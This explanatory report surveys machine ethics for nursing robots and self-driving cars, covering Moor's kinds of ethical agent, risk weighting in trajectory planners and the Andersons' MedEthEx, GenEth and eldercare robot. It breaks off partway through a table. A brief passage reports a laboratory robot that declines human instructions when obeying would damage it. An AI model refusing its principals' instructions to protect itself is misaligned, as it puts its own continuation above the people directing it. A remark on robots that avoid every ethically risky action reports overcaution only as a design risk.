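# Explicit ethical reasoning in nursing robots and self-driving vehicles

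## Nursing robots, self-driving vehicles and machines that reason about ethics

Machine ethics is a field of philosophy and engineering that studies how the choices a machine makes when nobody is telling it what to do can be ethically acceptable. Most writing on the ethics of artificial intelligence is instead about what people should do, such as what developers should build, what hospitals should buy and what regulators should forbid. In *Machine Ethics*, their introduction to a 2019 journal issue, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe machine ethics as much the smaller of these two branches.

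A nursing robot helps care for patients or older people in a hospital, rehabilitation centre, care home or private home. A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle that needs no human to steer or brake while its driving software is on. Some researchers want to build ethical principles into these machines and have the machines use them to choose how to act. Others think that careful design, regulation and human supervision work better.

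### Two ordinary decisions

When an older patient refuses the evening tablet a robot brings her, the robot has less information about the refusal than a nurse would. It may be able to identify her. *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2024), a survey of nursing robots, lists one that identifies patients by short-range radio tag and infrared. The robot may also have her prescription on file and a microphone to pick up her answer. Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti built a laboratory robot to sit in on conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. According to Winfield and colleagues, it sensed only how loudly the patient spoke, when he stood up to leave, and when the adviser asked him to take a medicine. No sensor detects why the older patient refuses her tablet. She may feel sick, be confused, or have thought about the side effects and decided against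 taking it.

The robot can accept the refusal, ask again, come back later or call a nurse. It usually has minutes to decide, and for many medicines much longer.

A car travelling at 50 km/h comes up behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h on a two-lane road. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, give the position and speed of the cyclist and the oncoming traffic. The car can stay behind, pass with a wide gap by moving towards the oncoming lane, or pass sooner with a narrow one. The wide gap reduces the danger to the cyclist but may increase it for the car's passengers and the people coming the other way. Staying behind delays the car's passengers. If the cyclist is 50 metres ahead, the car closes that distance in six seconds, and its software revises the planned path several times a second.

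A nursing robot has time to consult someone, but the most important fact is in the patient's mind. A self-driving car can measure most of what matters but must act at once, without consulting anyone. Neither machine can avoid a moral choice by doing nothing, because, as Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a decision not to act also has a moral side.

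The tablet and bicycle cases are more ordinary than the ones that made the subject famous. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opens with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it into one. This is a trolley-type dilemma, an imagined case in which every available action kills or injures someone and the agent must choose whom. In the tablet and bicycle cases nobody has to be harmed, and a machine in regular service would face such decisions all day.

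### Where ethics could enter the control chain

Robots work with sensors, data processing and actuators (the motors and other parts that move), as Soriano, Yasuhara and colleagues (2022), in *Robots and Robotics in Nursing*, put it. Engineers commonly divide the work into a chain of four stages:

1. Perception turns raw signals into a description, such as "cyclist, 50 metres ahead, 20 km/h".
2. Prediction estimates what the people nearby will do next, often as several possibilities with a probability for each.
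3. Choice of action compares the options open to the machine. In a car this is the work of the trajectory planner, the software that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds. A nursing robot may only have to pick from a handful of named actions.
4. Execution turns the chosen action into commands to wheels, brakes, arms or a loudspeaker.

Designers can make ethical choices before a machine runs, such as capping a car's speed near cyclists or having a robot refer every refusal of medication to a nurse. An article in Yale Scientific, a magazine published at Yale University, gives a patient's refusal of medication as an example of a situation that designers can foresee and settle in advance, as long as the robot's autonomy stays limited.

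An ethical component can also sit inside the third stage. Allen and colleagues describe how an engineer might see ethics as one more set of constraints on the program. The machine must never break a hard constraint, but it may relax a soft one to pursue other goals. For example, "never pass a cyclist closer than one metre" would be a hard constraint, while a preference for wider gaps, which the planner weighs against delay, would be a soft one.

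Another option is to leave the decision process unchanged and add a separate software component, which researchers call an ethical governor, between the third and fourth stages. It compares proposed or observed behaviour with ethical rules and can intervene.

All these designs depend on perception. Winfield and colleagues stress how hard it is for a machine to recognise that a person is at risk, and what the risk is. A frail patient is in more danger than a fit one, and the presence of a nurse also changes the situation. If the software mistakes a confused patient for a lucid one, it will act wrongly even if its principle about respecting her wishes is faultless.

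### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The usual terms for kinds of ethical robots come from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who set them out in 2006 and restated them for general readers in 2009. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* illustrates the simpler kinds with a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. The table applies Moor's four kinds to hospitals and roads.

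| Kind of agent | What defines it | Hospital example | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A delivery robot that arrives late with a painkiller | A robotaxi that takes work from a human driver |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design avoids unethical outcomes without representing any ethical principle | A dispensing machine that stops if the dose exceeds the prescription | A car with automatic emergency braking |
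| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical principles or values and uses them to choose among actions | A robot that weighs a patient's right to refuse against the harm of a missed dose | A car that compares paths by how fairly each spreads risk among the people nearby |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A human nurse | A human driver |

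Machine ethics is mostly about the step from implicit to explicit ethical agents, and the boundary between the two is blurry. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. For example, if a trajectory planner adds a large penalty whenever a path comes close to a cyclist, it is unclear whether that penalty is an ethical value or just a numerical safety margin.

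Whether a machine counts as an explicit ethical reasoner depends on the test. Tolmeijer and colleagues count a machine as explicit if normative premises (statements about what ought to happen) appear directly in its programming or reasoning. Moor's test is stricter, requiring an explicit agent to handle a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Even specialists classify the same machine differently. Briggs and Scheutz built a robot that declines an instruction if it calculates that obeying would damage it. The robot seems explicit because it reasons about obligation and permission, but Winfield and colleagues think "implicit" is the better label because the design only avoids bad outcomes for the robot itself. The weaker test is more useful for existing machines, since very few would pass Moor's.

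Ethical awareness, a related term, means using ethical principles to evaluate alternative actions before choosing one. A car has ethical awareness if it scores three ways of passing a cyclist by the danger each poses to the cyclist, but not if it simply keeps a fixed minimum gap. The term does not imply consciousness. Moor illustrates this with a chess program, which is not conscious of anything but plays well because it receives the right information and processes it well.

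### What is in service in 2026

Automated vehicles now carry passengers commercially. In *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*, Hively (2026) reported in September that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla were expanding their robotaxi services and that some riders had experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes.

Hospital robots are more varied, and most do simpler jobs. A November 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues includes several commercial products. TUG carries medicines and supplies around a hospital and calls lifts over the wireless network. Moxi gathers supplies, hands out protective equipment and delivers medication. LightStrike disinfects a room with pulsed ultraviolet light in 20 minutes. Paro, a robotic baby seal, keeps dementia patients company. The survey also lists research machines, including Robear, which lifts patients, the general-purpose PR2, and RABBIT, which washes people in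 bed. Wang and colleagues report that cost, technical limits, public acceptance and unsettled legal and ethical questions still hinder widespread use.

The delivery robots mostly bring medicines to wards and staff, so a patient who refuses medicine normally tells a nurse. The closest match in the survey to the robot with the tablet is HomeMate, a companion robot that reminds older people to take their medication.

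Surveys of the field have not documented any of these products as an explicit ethical agent. Wang and colleagues' table of home-care robots has a column for ethical considerations, but the entries are privacy, dignity and informed consent, which are duties of the people who deploy the robot. In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings and far from practical use. A year later, Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers on 48 ethical machines. Their total is larger because they included software, as well as designs that existed only on paper if the description was detailed enough to build from. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey, suggests that the stronger notions of an artificial moral agent may not describe anything that exists at present.

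This evidence is incomplete because the two counts are six and seven years old and robotaxi companies do not publish the full workings of their planning software. A company could be weighing the safety of cyclists against that of passengers on ethical grounds without outsiders knowing.

### Outcomes, duties and how a machine could acquire them

A machine that represents ethical principles needs some to represent, and moral philosophy offers rival families of them. Consequentialism judges an action by its outcomes. In the version that Jeremy Bentham made famous, the right action is the one that produces the greatest net pleasure for everyone it affects, and a program can do the sum:

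total = sum over all persons of (intensity × duration × probability)

An example with invented numbers shows how a consequentialist calculation would handle a patient's refusal of a tablet. If a missed dose brings a 10% chance of two days of pain at intensity −2, accepting the refusal scores 0.1 × 2 × −2 = −0.4. The example also assumes that asking again has an even chance of changing the patient's mind, which halves the expected pain to −0.2, and that it certainly annoys her, at intensity −1, for a quarter of an hour, or about 0.01 of a day. Asking again therefore scores −0.21, which is better than accepting the refusal. It would also score better after a second or third refusal, as long as another request still had a fair chance of success. The calculation leaves out the fact that the decision is hers. A consequentialist can fix this by counting disrespect for her wishes as a bad outcome,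 but someone then has to put a number on that disrespect.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some actions are right or wrong for reasons other than their results. In the strictest versions, duties are absolute. In 1930, the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming others.

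Medicine has its own shorter list, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published in 1979:

- **Autonomy**: respect a patient's decision, if she understands her situation and is free of pressure and of conditions that distort her judgement.
- **Beneficence**: promote the patient's welfare.
- **Non-maleficence**: do not harm the patient.
- **Justice**: distribute the benefits and burdens of care fairly.

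When the patient refuses the tablet, autonomy conflicts with beneficence, and also with non-maleficence if missing the dose is dangerous. Road traffic has no list of principles with the same standing, but Ross's duties apply well enough: the car should not harm the cyclist, should take its passengers to the promised destination, and should distribute risk justly. Ross did not rank these duties. He left weighing them to judgement in each case, but a machine needs a procedure for doing so.

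Engineers have two basic ways to provide one, and a third that mixes them. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, gave these their names. Top-down design starts from a theory or a set of rules and encodes it. Bottom-up design has the machine learn from examples or experience. Hybrid design combines the two. (Winfield and colleagues use "top-down" and "bottom-up" the other way round, which can confuse anyone reading both.)

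Top-down design lets an engineer point to the rule behind an action. But Allen and colleagues argue that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions or none, and that no computer can add up all the consequences of an action because they continue without limit.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a large bottom-up example, Delphi, a language model that learned from 1.7 million human annotations about everyday morality. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) reports the criticism that such systems give no transparent justification for their verdicts. Learning can also introduce a moral theory that nobody chose. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by collecting numerical rewards, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that assigning numbers to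 the outcomes of actions naturally tends towards consequentialism.

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* reports the criticism that hybrид systems without an explicit ethical theory can inherit both the rigidity of rules and the opacity of learning. It also classifies as a hybrid the system that Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented in 2006, which does have an explicit ethical theory. That system starts from prima facie duties of medical ethics and learns from cases how to weigh them when they conflict.

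## Why some researchers want ethical principles inside the machine

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, helped to build the 2006 system that learns how to weigh medical duties. Four years later they made the case for such machines to general readers in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. Their main argument concerns situations that nobody foresaw. Laid out in steps, it runs:

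1. Nursing robots and self-driving vehicles act without a person approving each choice.
2. Their choices affect people's interests.
3. Designers cannot list in advance every situation the machines will meet.
4. Therefore the machines need ethical principles that they can apply to new situations.

### Testing the argument from unforeseen situations

Few machines are wholly unsupervised. Winfield and colleagues prefer "supervised autonomy", because a person usually monitors the machine and can intervene. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) likewise calls a system autonomous if it can operate and decide without supervision "to a certain extent". The argument for building ethical principles into the machine works with this weaker sense, as long as the machine sometimes has to act before anyone can step in. A nursing robot whose patient refuses a tablet can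 usually wait for a nurse, but a car often has no time to wait for its driver. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) cites simulator experiments suggesting that a driver who has been reading or napping may need up to 40 seconds to understand the road again. A typical accident allows one or two seconds, and a robotaxi may have no driver to alert.

The machines' choices affect people even when nobody's health is at stake. In the Andersons' opening example, two care-home residents want the television remote at the same time, and the robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before. The other resident is upset until the robot explains that she had her turn yesterday.

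In Lin's example of a deer in the road, the best response depends on facts such as whether the road is wet, a lorry is close behind, traffic is coming the other way, the car has a paved shoulder to steer onto, or children are on board. Ten such yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, argue that a principle works better than a list of verdicts because the ethics of an action depends on far fewer features, such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. Designers can write one rule about those features instead of a verdict for every combination of facts.

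A robot that follows an ethical principle still depends on its designers' foresight, because it can only weigh the facts it is given. The Andersons' demonstration robot, a small humanoid called Nao, reminded patients to take medicine, using a doctor's estimates of how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. Suppose a patient refuses because a nurse has already given her the tablet. The doctor's estimates don't cover that, so the robot would treat her refusal as a missed dose and in time remind her again. Charisi and colleagues think explicit, logic-based reasoning is best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the context. The Andersons start from nearly the opposite case, situations that designers did not foresee.

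The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. A traffic light works unsupervised, divides waiting time and danger between drivers and pedestrians, and operates in some situations its engineers did not foresee. It has no ethical principles and seems to need none, because the timing they chose works tolerably well even in those situations. A nursing robot or a car could also handle unexpected situations with a fixed default, such as calling a nurse or braking. The argument therefore needs the further premise that fixed defaults do worse than ethical principles would.

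The Andersons warn in Scientific American that a robot that avoids every action that might raise an ethical concern could miss chances to improve people's lives greatly. Lin similarly argues that slamming on the brakes on a wet road, or with a tailgater behind, may be more dangerous than steering round an obstacle or driving over a small one.

These examples are evidence against crude defaults, but they are weaker evidence against a refined one, such as "brake unless a vehicle is close behind", which an engineer can write in ordinary safety terms. The Andersons compared their system's answers with those of ethicists but not with the behavior of a robot that follows a sensible default, so their results don't show whether principles work better.

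### Giving reasons, and staying where ethicists agree

The Andersons' second argument is that a machine with explicit principles can justify its actions. The resident who lost the remote gets a reason she can assess and dispute. In the design the Andersons describe, the machine can trace an action to the part of the principle that selected it, and then to the cases the principle came from.

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Noah Goodall, a transport engineer in Virginia, wants a self-driving car to choose its actions by multiplying the severity of each possible bad event by its probability. After a crash, investigators could use the calculation to work out why the car behaved as it did, which is much harder with a system that learned its behaviour from data.

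The argument from justification supports explicit principles better than the argument from unforeseen situations does, because nobody can cite a principle that isn't written down. But an implicit ethical agent can also give a clear reason, as when a dispensing machine logs "dose exceeds prescription." Ethical principles add something when the person affected wants to know why someone else's interests were put ahead of hers, since a record of sensor readings and speeds would not explain that.

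In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson also call it unwise to let a system operate in a domain where ethicists cannot reach a consensus. They expect consensus to be common, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

This limit fits poorly with the argument from unforeseen situations, since ethicists cannot have agreed about a case nobody has thought of. The Andersons answer that agreement on known cases supports provisional judgments on new ones. That is reasonable when the new case differs only in degree, but less so when it contains something the old cases lacked, like the tablet a nurse had already given.

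Anderson and Anderson put questions from four domains to five ethicists, who broadly agreed about medication reminders. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has decided about treatment. A patient who says "later" falls in the first domain, and one who has thought about the side effects and said no falls in the second. A robot that cannot determine why a patient refused therefore cannot determine whether it is acting within its limits.

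### How ordinary driving distributes risk

Goodall and Lin make a case for ethical principles in cars that does not depend on rare or unforeseen events. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) notes that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded articulated lorry about eight, and that nobody can predict with certainty what everyone nearby will do in that time. Driving at any useful speed therefore involves risk, and the car, "or the programmer in advance", has to decide how much to accept and who should bear it.

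Following distance, lane position, the gap left for a pedestrian and the moment of braking all affect how risk is divided among road users. Goodall's clearest example comes from a 2014 patent by Dolgov and Urmson. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large lorry on its left and a small car on its right. If the software aims for the greatest overall safety, it keeps further from the lorry and closer to the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less harm in total. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would then have slightly more crashes than lorry drivers, because the software had moved risk from one group to the other without either being consulted.

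Another patent, which Teller and Lombrozo wrote for Google, shows where the values enter. A car is waiting behind a lorry that hides the traffic light, and its software works out whether to pull into the left lane for a better view. Each bad event gets a penalty equal to its magnitude times its probability. Three of the patent's examples are:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
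| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses the information its camera has from its present position | 10 | 10% | 1 |

On these figures, a one-in-100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing a camera view. Better data could correct the probabilities but could not show that the magnitude assigned to hitting the pedestrian should be 100,000 rather than a million. At a million, the pedestrian penalty would be 10, more than three times the other two penalties combined. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are only examples and that no car may ever have used them.

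Lin concludes that engineers cannot discover such weights and that people have to choose them, so ethics is "already implied in the design process". He adds that programmers have less excuse than drivers for a bad decision, because a driver who swerves to miss an animal has a split second to react, while a programmer makes the same decision at a desk, perhaps a year or more earlier.

Recent work on motion planning supports the claim that a planner's goal changes who is in danger. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that a planner that balanced the risks of all road users reduced overall risk the most, but exposed the car itself to slightly more risk.

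The argument shows that a trajectory planner embodies an ethical choice whether or not anyone wrote one down, but it does not show that the car must reason about that choice. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, holds that companies need to program decisions such as following distance in advance so that the car can make explicit use of ethical considerations. But a company could debate the right distance, publish its reasons and install a fixed number, and the car would remain an implicit ethical agent. The argument most directly supports the claim that people should choose the weights knowingly.

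### Rare crashes and the law

Goodall disputes the objection that automated cars will crash too rarely for their ethics to matter. Even faultless cars sharing the road only with each other, Goodall argues, would meet animals, pedestrians and cyclists, which were involved in roughly 256,000, 73,000 and 51,000 crashes respectively in the United States in 2000. Human drivers are also hard to predict. Some speed towards a stationary queue and move into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until then they look just like drivers about to hit the queue, and an automated car that took evasive action every time would itself be a danger.

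Goodall's better reply is that driving involves ethical decisions even without a crash, so the argument holds even if crashes are rare. For example, crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room shifts risk from one person to another, even when nobody is hurt. Goodall blames the trolley problem for the impression that ethical decisions on the road are rare, because critics can dismiss a choice between two certain deaths as unrealistic and then dismiss the whole subject.

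Another objection is that a car only has to obey the law. Goodall borrows a counterexample from Lin, in which a fallen branch blocks the lane on a road with a double yellow line. If nothing is coming, a reasonable driver crosses the line to go round the branch, but a car that strictly follows the law waits until someone removes it. Legislators could add an exception, but a computer would then need exact definitions of "obstruction" and "safe", and its sensor readings are always somewhat uncertain.

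Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, concedes that the problem would be solved if legislators wrote enough law in a form computers could understand. This implies that a car needs sufficiently detailed instructions, whatever their source, rather than moral reasoning. His objection to relying on the law also applies to ethical principles, since "safe" is no easier to define in a principle than in a statute. He also finds no obvious way to encode complex human morals in software.

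### In what sense the machines are moral agents

Winfield and colleagues write that near-future systems are "inevitably" moral agents, because driverless cars and programs that diagnose illness will have to make choices with ethical consequences. This is true if a moral agent is anything that selects actions which can help or harm people. In Moor's terms, such a machine is only an ethical-impact agent, and it need not understand right and wrong or be something anyone could blame. Winfield and colleagues themselves say that robots have no intentions and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions.

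They want all such machines to be implicit ethical agents, and they do not use the claim to argue that explicit ones are necessary. They describe explicit ethical agents as neither inevitable nor imminent, and doubt whether anyone should build them.

They also quote a more demanding claim by Wallach and Allen, that a system meant to minimise harm must in some sense be aware of the harm it could do and choose its actions accordingly. An emergency brake arguably does this already, since it predicts a collision and acts to prevent it. But prediction is not enough when reducing the danger to one person increases it for another, as when a car gives a cyclist more room by moving towards oncoming traffic. The software then needs a way to compare harms to different people, and that comparison is ethical.

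### Hospital and road compared

The premises are not equally strong in the two settings.

| Premise | Nursing robot | Self-driving vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The machine must act before a person can step in | Weaker: a refused tablet usually leaves time to call a nurse | Stronger: an emergency may allow a second or two |
| Its choices affect people's interests | Strong: health, consent, privacy and fair treatment | Strong: mainly injury and death |
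| Designers cannot list every situation | Weak for a robot that only gives reminders, stronger for one that does many jobs | Strong: weather, animals and other drivers combine in endless ways |
| A fixed default does worse than principles | Weaker: calling a nurse is usually a good default, though it costs staff time | Stronger: braking can cause a crash, and every lane position gives some risk to somebody |

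A nursing robot's decisions involve a wider range of moral considerations than a car's, including consent. The patient can say what she wants, and the robot can ask again or explain. For self-driving cars, Goodall recommends questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, know about it and had any say in it. A cyclist whom a car is about to overtake has almost never had a say in the risk.

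Nursing robots raise privacy questions that hardly arise when one car overtakes another. The Andersons' robot emails a doctor if a patient's refusal could harm her or deprive her of considerable benefit. It weighs her benefit, the harm to her and her autonomy, but has no separate duty of privacy, even though the email discloses something she may have wanted to keep to herself.

A care robot also meets the same people every day. It can give one resident the remote today because the other had it yesterday, and a patient it reminds too often may stop listening to it. A self-driving car passes strangers, so if it puts a cyclist at risk today, it cannot make up for that tomorrow. Its driving can be fair only in how it treats cyclists in general, over millions of encounters.

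## A principle learned from ethicists' verdicts

W. D. Ross left the weighing of prima facie duties to human judgement, which a program cannot draw on. The Andersons instead ask ethicists for verdicts on particular cases and have a program find a rule that fits those verdicts. They first applied this method to a program that advises health workers, and later to a robot that chooses its own next action.

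In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe their earliest program, Jeremy, which uses Bentham's utilitarian calculation rather than duties. The user rates the pleasure or displeasure each person would get from an action, from −2 to +2, and estimates how likely that effect is. The program picks the action with the highest total. They moved on from this approach because most ethicists believe that it can justify violating one person's rights to benefit others.

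### MedEthEx and the refused antibiotic

MedEthEx, the program that followed, advises a health worker whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, and leaves out justice.

Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. On non-maleficence, for example, −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe harm that the other action would have prevented. Autonomy has only three possible scores in this dilemma:

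- −1 for trying again
- +1 for accepting a refusal that the worker believes is not fully autonomous
- +2 for accepting a refusal that the worker believes is fully autonomous

One of the cases concerns a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. Trying again scores +2 on non-maleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The correct verdict, according to Anderson and colleagues, is to accept, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one:

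(−2 − 2, −2 − 2, 2 − (−1)) = (−4, −4, +3)

The table lists scores in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy. A positive difference favours the preferred action, and a negative one favours the rejected action. MedEthEx learned from this case and three others.

| Refusal | Verdict | Accept | Try again | Better minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, +3 |
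| Medicine that only eases a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, by a patient who has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | +2, +2, −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, by a patient whose doctor suspects depression | Try again | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, +4, −2 |

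Anderson and colleagues turned the verdicts into a rule using inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that takes examples labelled true or false and searches for if-then rules that cover every true example and no false one. Here each example is a claim that one action is better than another. The program also gets the reverse of each verdict, labelled false, so four verdicts make eight examples.

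MedEthEx found that one action is preferable to another if any of these four lines is true, where Δ means the first action's score minus the second's:

```
Δnon-maleficence ≥ −4  and  Δbeneficence ≥ −4  and  Δautonomy ≥ 3
or
Δnon-maleficence ≥ −1  and  Δbeneficence ≥ −3  and  Δautonomy ≥ −1
or
Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1   and  Δbeneficence ≥ −4  and  Δautonomy ≥ −2
or
Δnon-maleficence ≥ −4  and  Δbeneficence ≥ 3   and  Δautonomy ≥ −2
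```

No difference can be lower than −4, so a bound of −4 excludes nothing. In the antibiotic case, accepting meets the top line because its autonomy difference is 3. Trying again has the differences (+4, +4, −3) and fails all four lines, since every line requires an autonomy difference of at least −2. The rule therefore recommends accepting.

In ordinary language, the worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead either to some harm or to the loss of a large benefit. The system learned this principle from ethicists' verdicts. Anderson and colleagues point out that it also agrees with Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good.

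### What the rule adds to the four verdicts

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal. The program learned a rule from the ethicists' verdicts on four cases and applied it to the other 14. Twelve of the resulting answers follow from the verdicts by simple reasoning. For example, if a worker should accept an autonomous refusal even when the patient may die, she should also accept one that will only cause him discomfort.

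The other two answers are guesses. They cover cases where the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and would cause harm, but treatment would not improve the patient's quality of life. The rule recommends trying again, which seems sensible, though no ethicist's verdict confirms this. Anderson and colleagues accept that some of the rule's coverage is speculative and would revise the rule if an ethicist disagreed.

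A simpler method would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues rejected it as unable to express how the duties relate. For example, no set of positive weights fits both their chemotherapy verdict and their antibiotic verdict. Let N, B and A be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The chemotherapy verdict requires 2N + 2B to be greater than 2A, so N + B must be greater than A. The antibiotic verdict requires 3A to be greater than 4N + 4B, so N + B must be less than three-quarters of A.

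But this difficulty depends on the scoring scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would give the same answer as the learned rule in all 18 cases. Choosing the scale is an ethical judgement about how much more a fully autonomous refusal should count.

### GenEth and the driver who weaves

MedEthEx came with its duties already chosen. GenEth, a tool intended for any field, starts with no duties and adds them as an ethicist enters cases (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). In one demonstration, a driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the car's software can take control or leave the driver alone.

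In the first case, there is an object in the road and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist's verdict is to leave the driver alone. She names three relevant features, which GenEth turns into duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. The two actions differ only in autonomy, so the differences are (0, 0, +2) for the preferred action and (0, 0, −2) for its reverse.

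GenEth then searches for a rule:

1. It starts with the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2), which make every action preferable to every other.
2. It raises the bounds until the rule no longer covers the reverse case. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough.
3. The next case has a driver weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the verdict is to take control. The differences are (0, +2, −2). The existing rule gets this wrong, since it rejects taking control and covers the reverse.
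4. GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds. No single set of bounds fits both verdicts, so it adds an alternative. An action is now preferable if its lane difference is at least 1, or if its lane and autonomy differences are both at least −1.

Contradictions help build the list of duties. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, and both verdicts are correct, the scores must have left something out. Either one case has a feature the other lacks, or a feature is stronger in one case and needs a wider scale. The fourth driving case, in which a bale of hay lies ahead and a vehicle follows close behind, required widening the scale for harm to people from ±1 to ±2.

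### When a robot should stop waiting

MedEthEx only gives advice. *METHAD* describes another advisory algorithm, which Meier, Hein and colleagues developed in Munich for moral dilemmas in medical institutions. The Andersons wanted a machine that would act. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) took up eldercare, and their later papers describe EthEl as a robot that reminds care home residents to take their medicine and tells a nurse if they don't.

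GenEth produced a rule for this task from an ethicist's verdicts. As Anderson and Anderson print it, notifying an overseer, such as a nurse, is preferable to not notifying one if:

```
Δminimise harm ≥ 1
or
Δmaximise benefit ≥ 3
or
Δminimise harm ≥ −1  and  Δmaximise benefit ≥ −3  and  Δmaximise autonomy ≥ −1
```

The next table shows the rule applied to a patient who refuses her tablet, with scores in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. The harm and autonomy scores in the last row come from Anderson and Anderson's example, and the other figures are illustrative.

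| Time since refusal | Notify | Do not notify | Notify minus do not notify | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs her nothing yet | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Do not notify |
| Waiting would cost her a little comfort | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Do not notify |
| Waiting would cause her harm | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | Notify |

The choice changes when the harm difference reaches 2, because the rule requires a difference of only 1. The autonomy scores are the same in all three rows, so her refusal counts equally in each. Losing a large benefit would also change the choice, since scores of +2 and −2 differ by 4.

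Anderson and Anderson tried this in their Nao prototype. An overseer entered the time of the dose, estimates of the harm from missing it, the medicine's expected benefit and how long it would take the patient to lose that benefit. The robot used these figures to raise or lower the duty scores as the hours passed.

In the scenario written for EthEl, a resident is busy talking and says he will take his medicine later. The robot accepts this because his autonomy outweighs the small benefit of taking it now. Later it reminds him again because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the reminder. The robot explains why it cannot accept another delay, gets no answer and fetches a nurse.

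### How the eldercare robot chooses its next action

The later version has more to choose from than notifying or not notifying. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, report versions in simulation and on a physical robot. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out its cycle:

1. The robot reduces its sensor data and initial settings to ten yes-or-no perceptions. They include "battery low", "medication reminder time", "refused medication" and "ignored warning".
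2. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, turns the perceptions into a table of scores. The table has a row for each of six actions and a column for each of seven duties.
3. A sorting program uses the learned principle to compare the actions in pairs and puts them in order of ethical preference.
4. The robot carries out the action at the top.

The six actions are to charge the battery, remind the patient, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn her that the robot will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, and look for a task. The duties include keeping the robot ready for work, so the robot weighs charging against care on the same scale.

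*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) shows a filled-in table of scores for six actions. All six score zero on minimising harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility, so this report omits those columns.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
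| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
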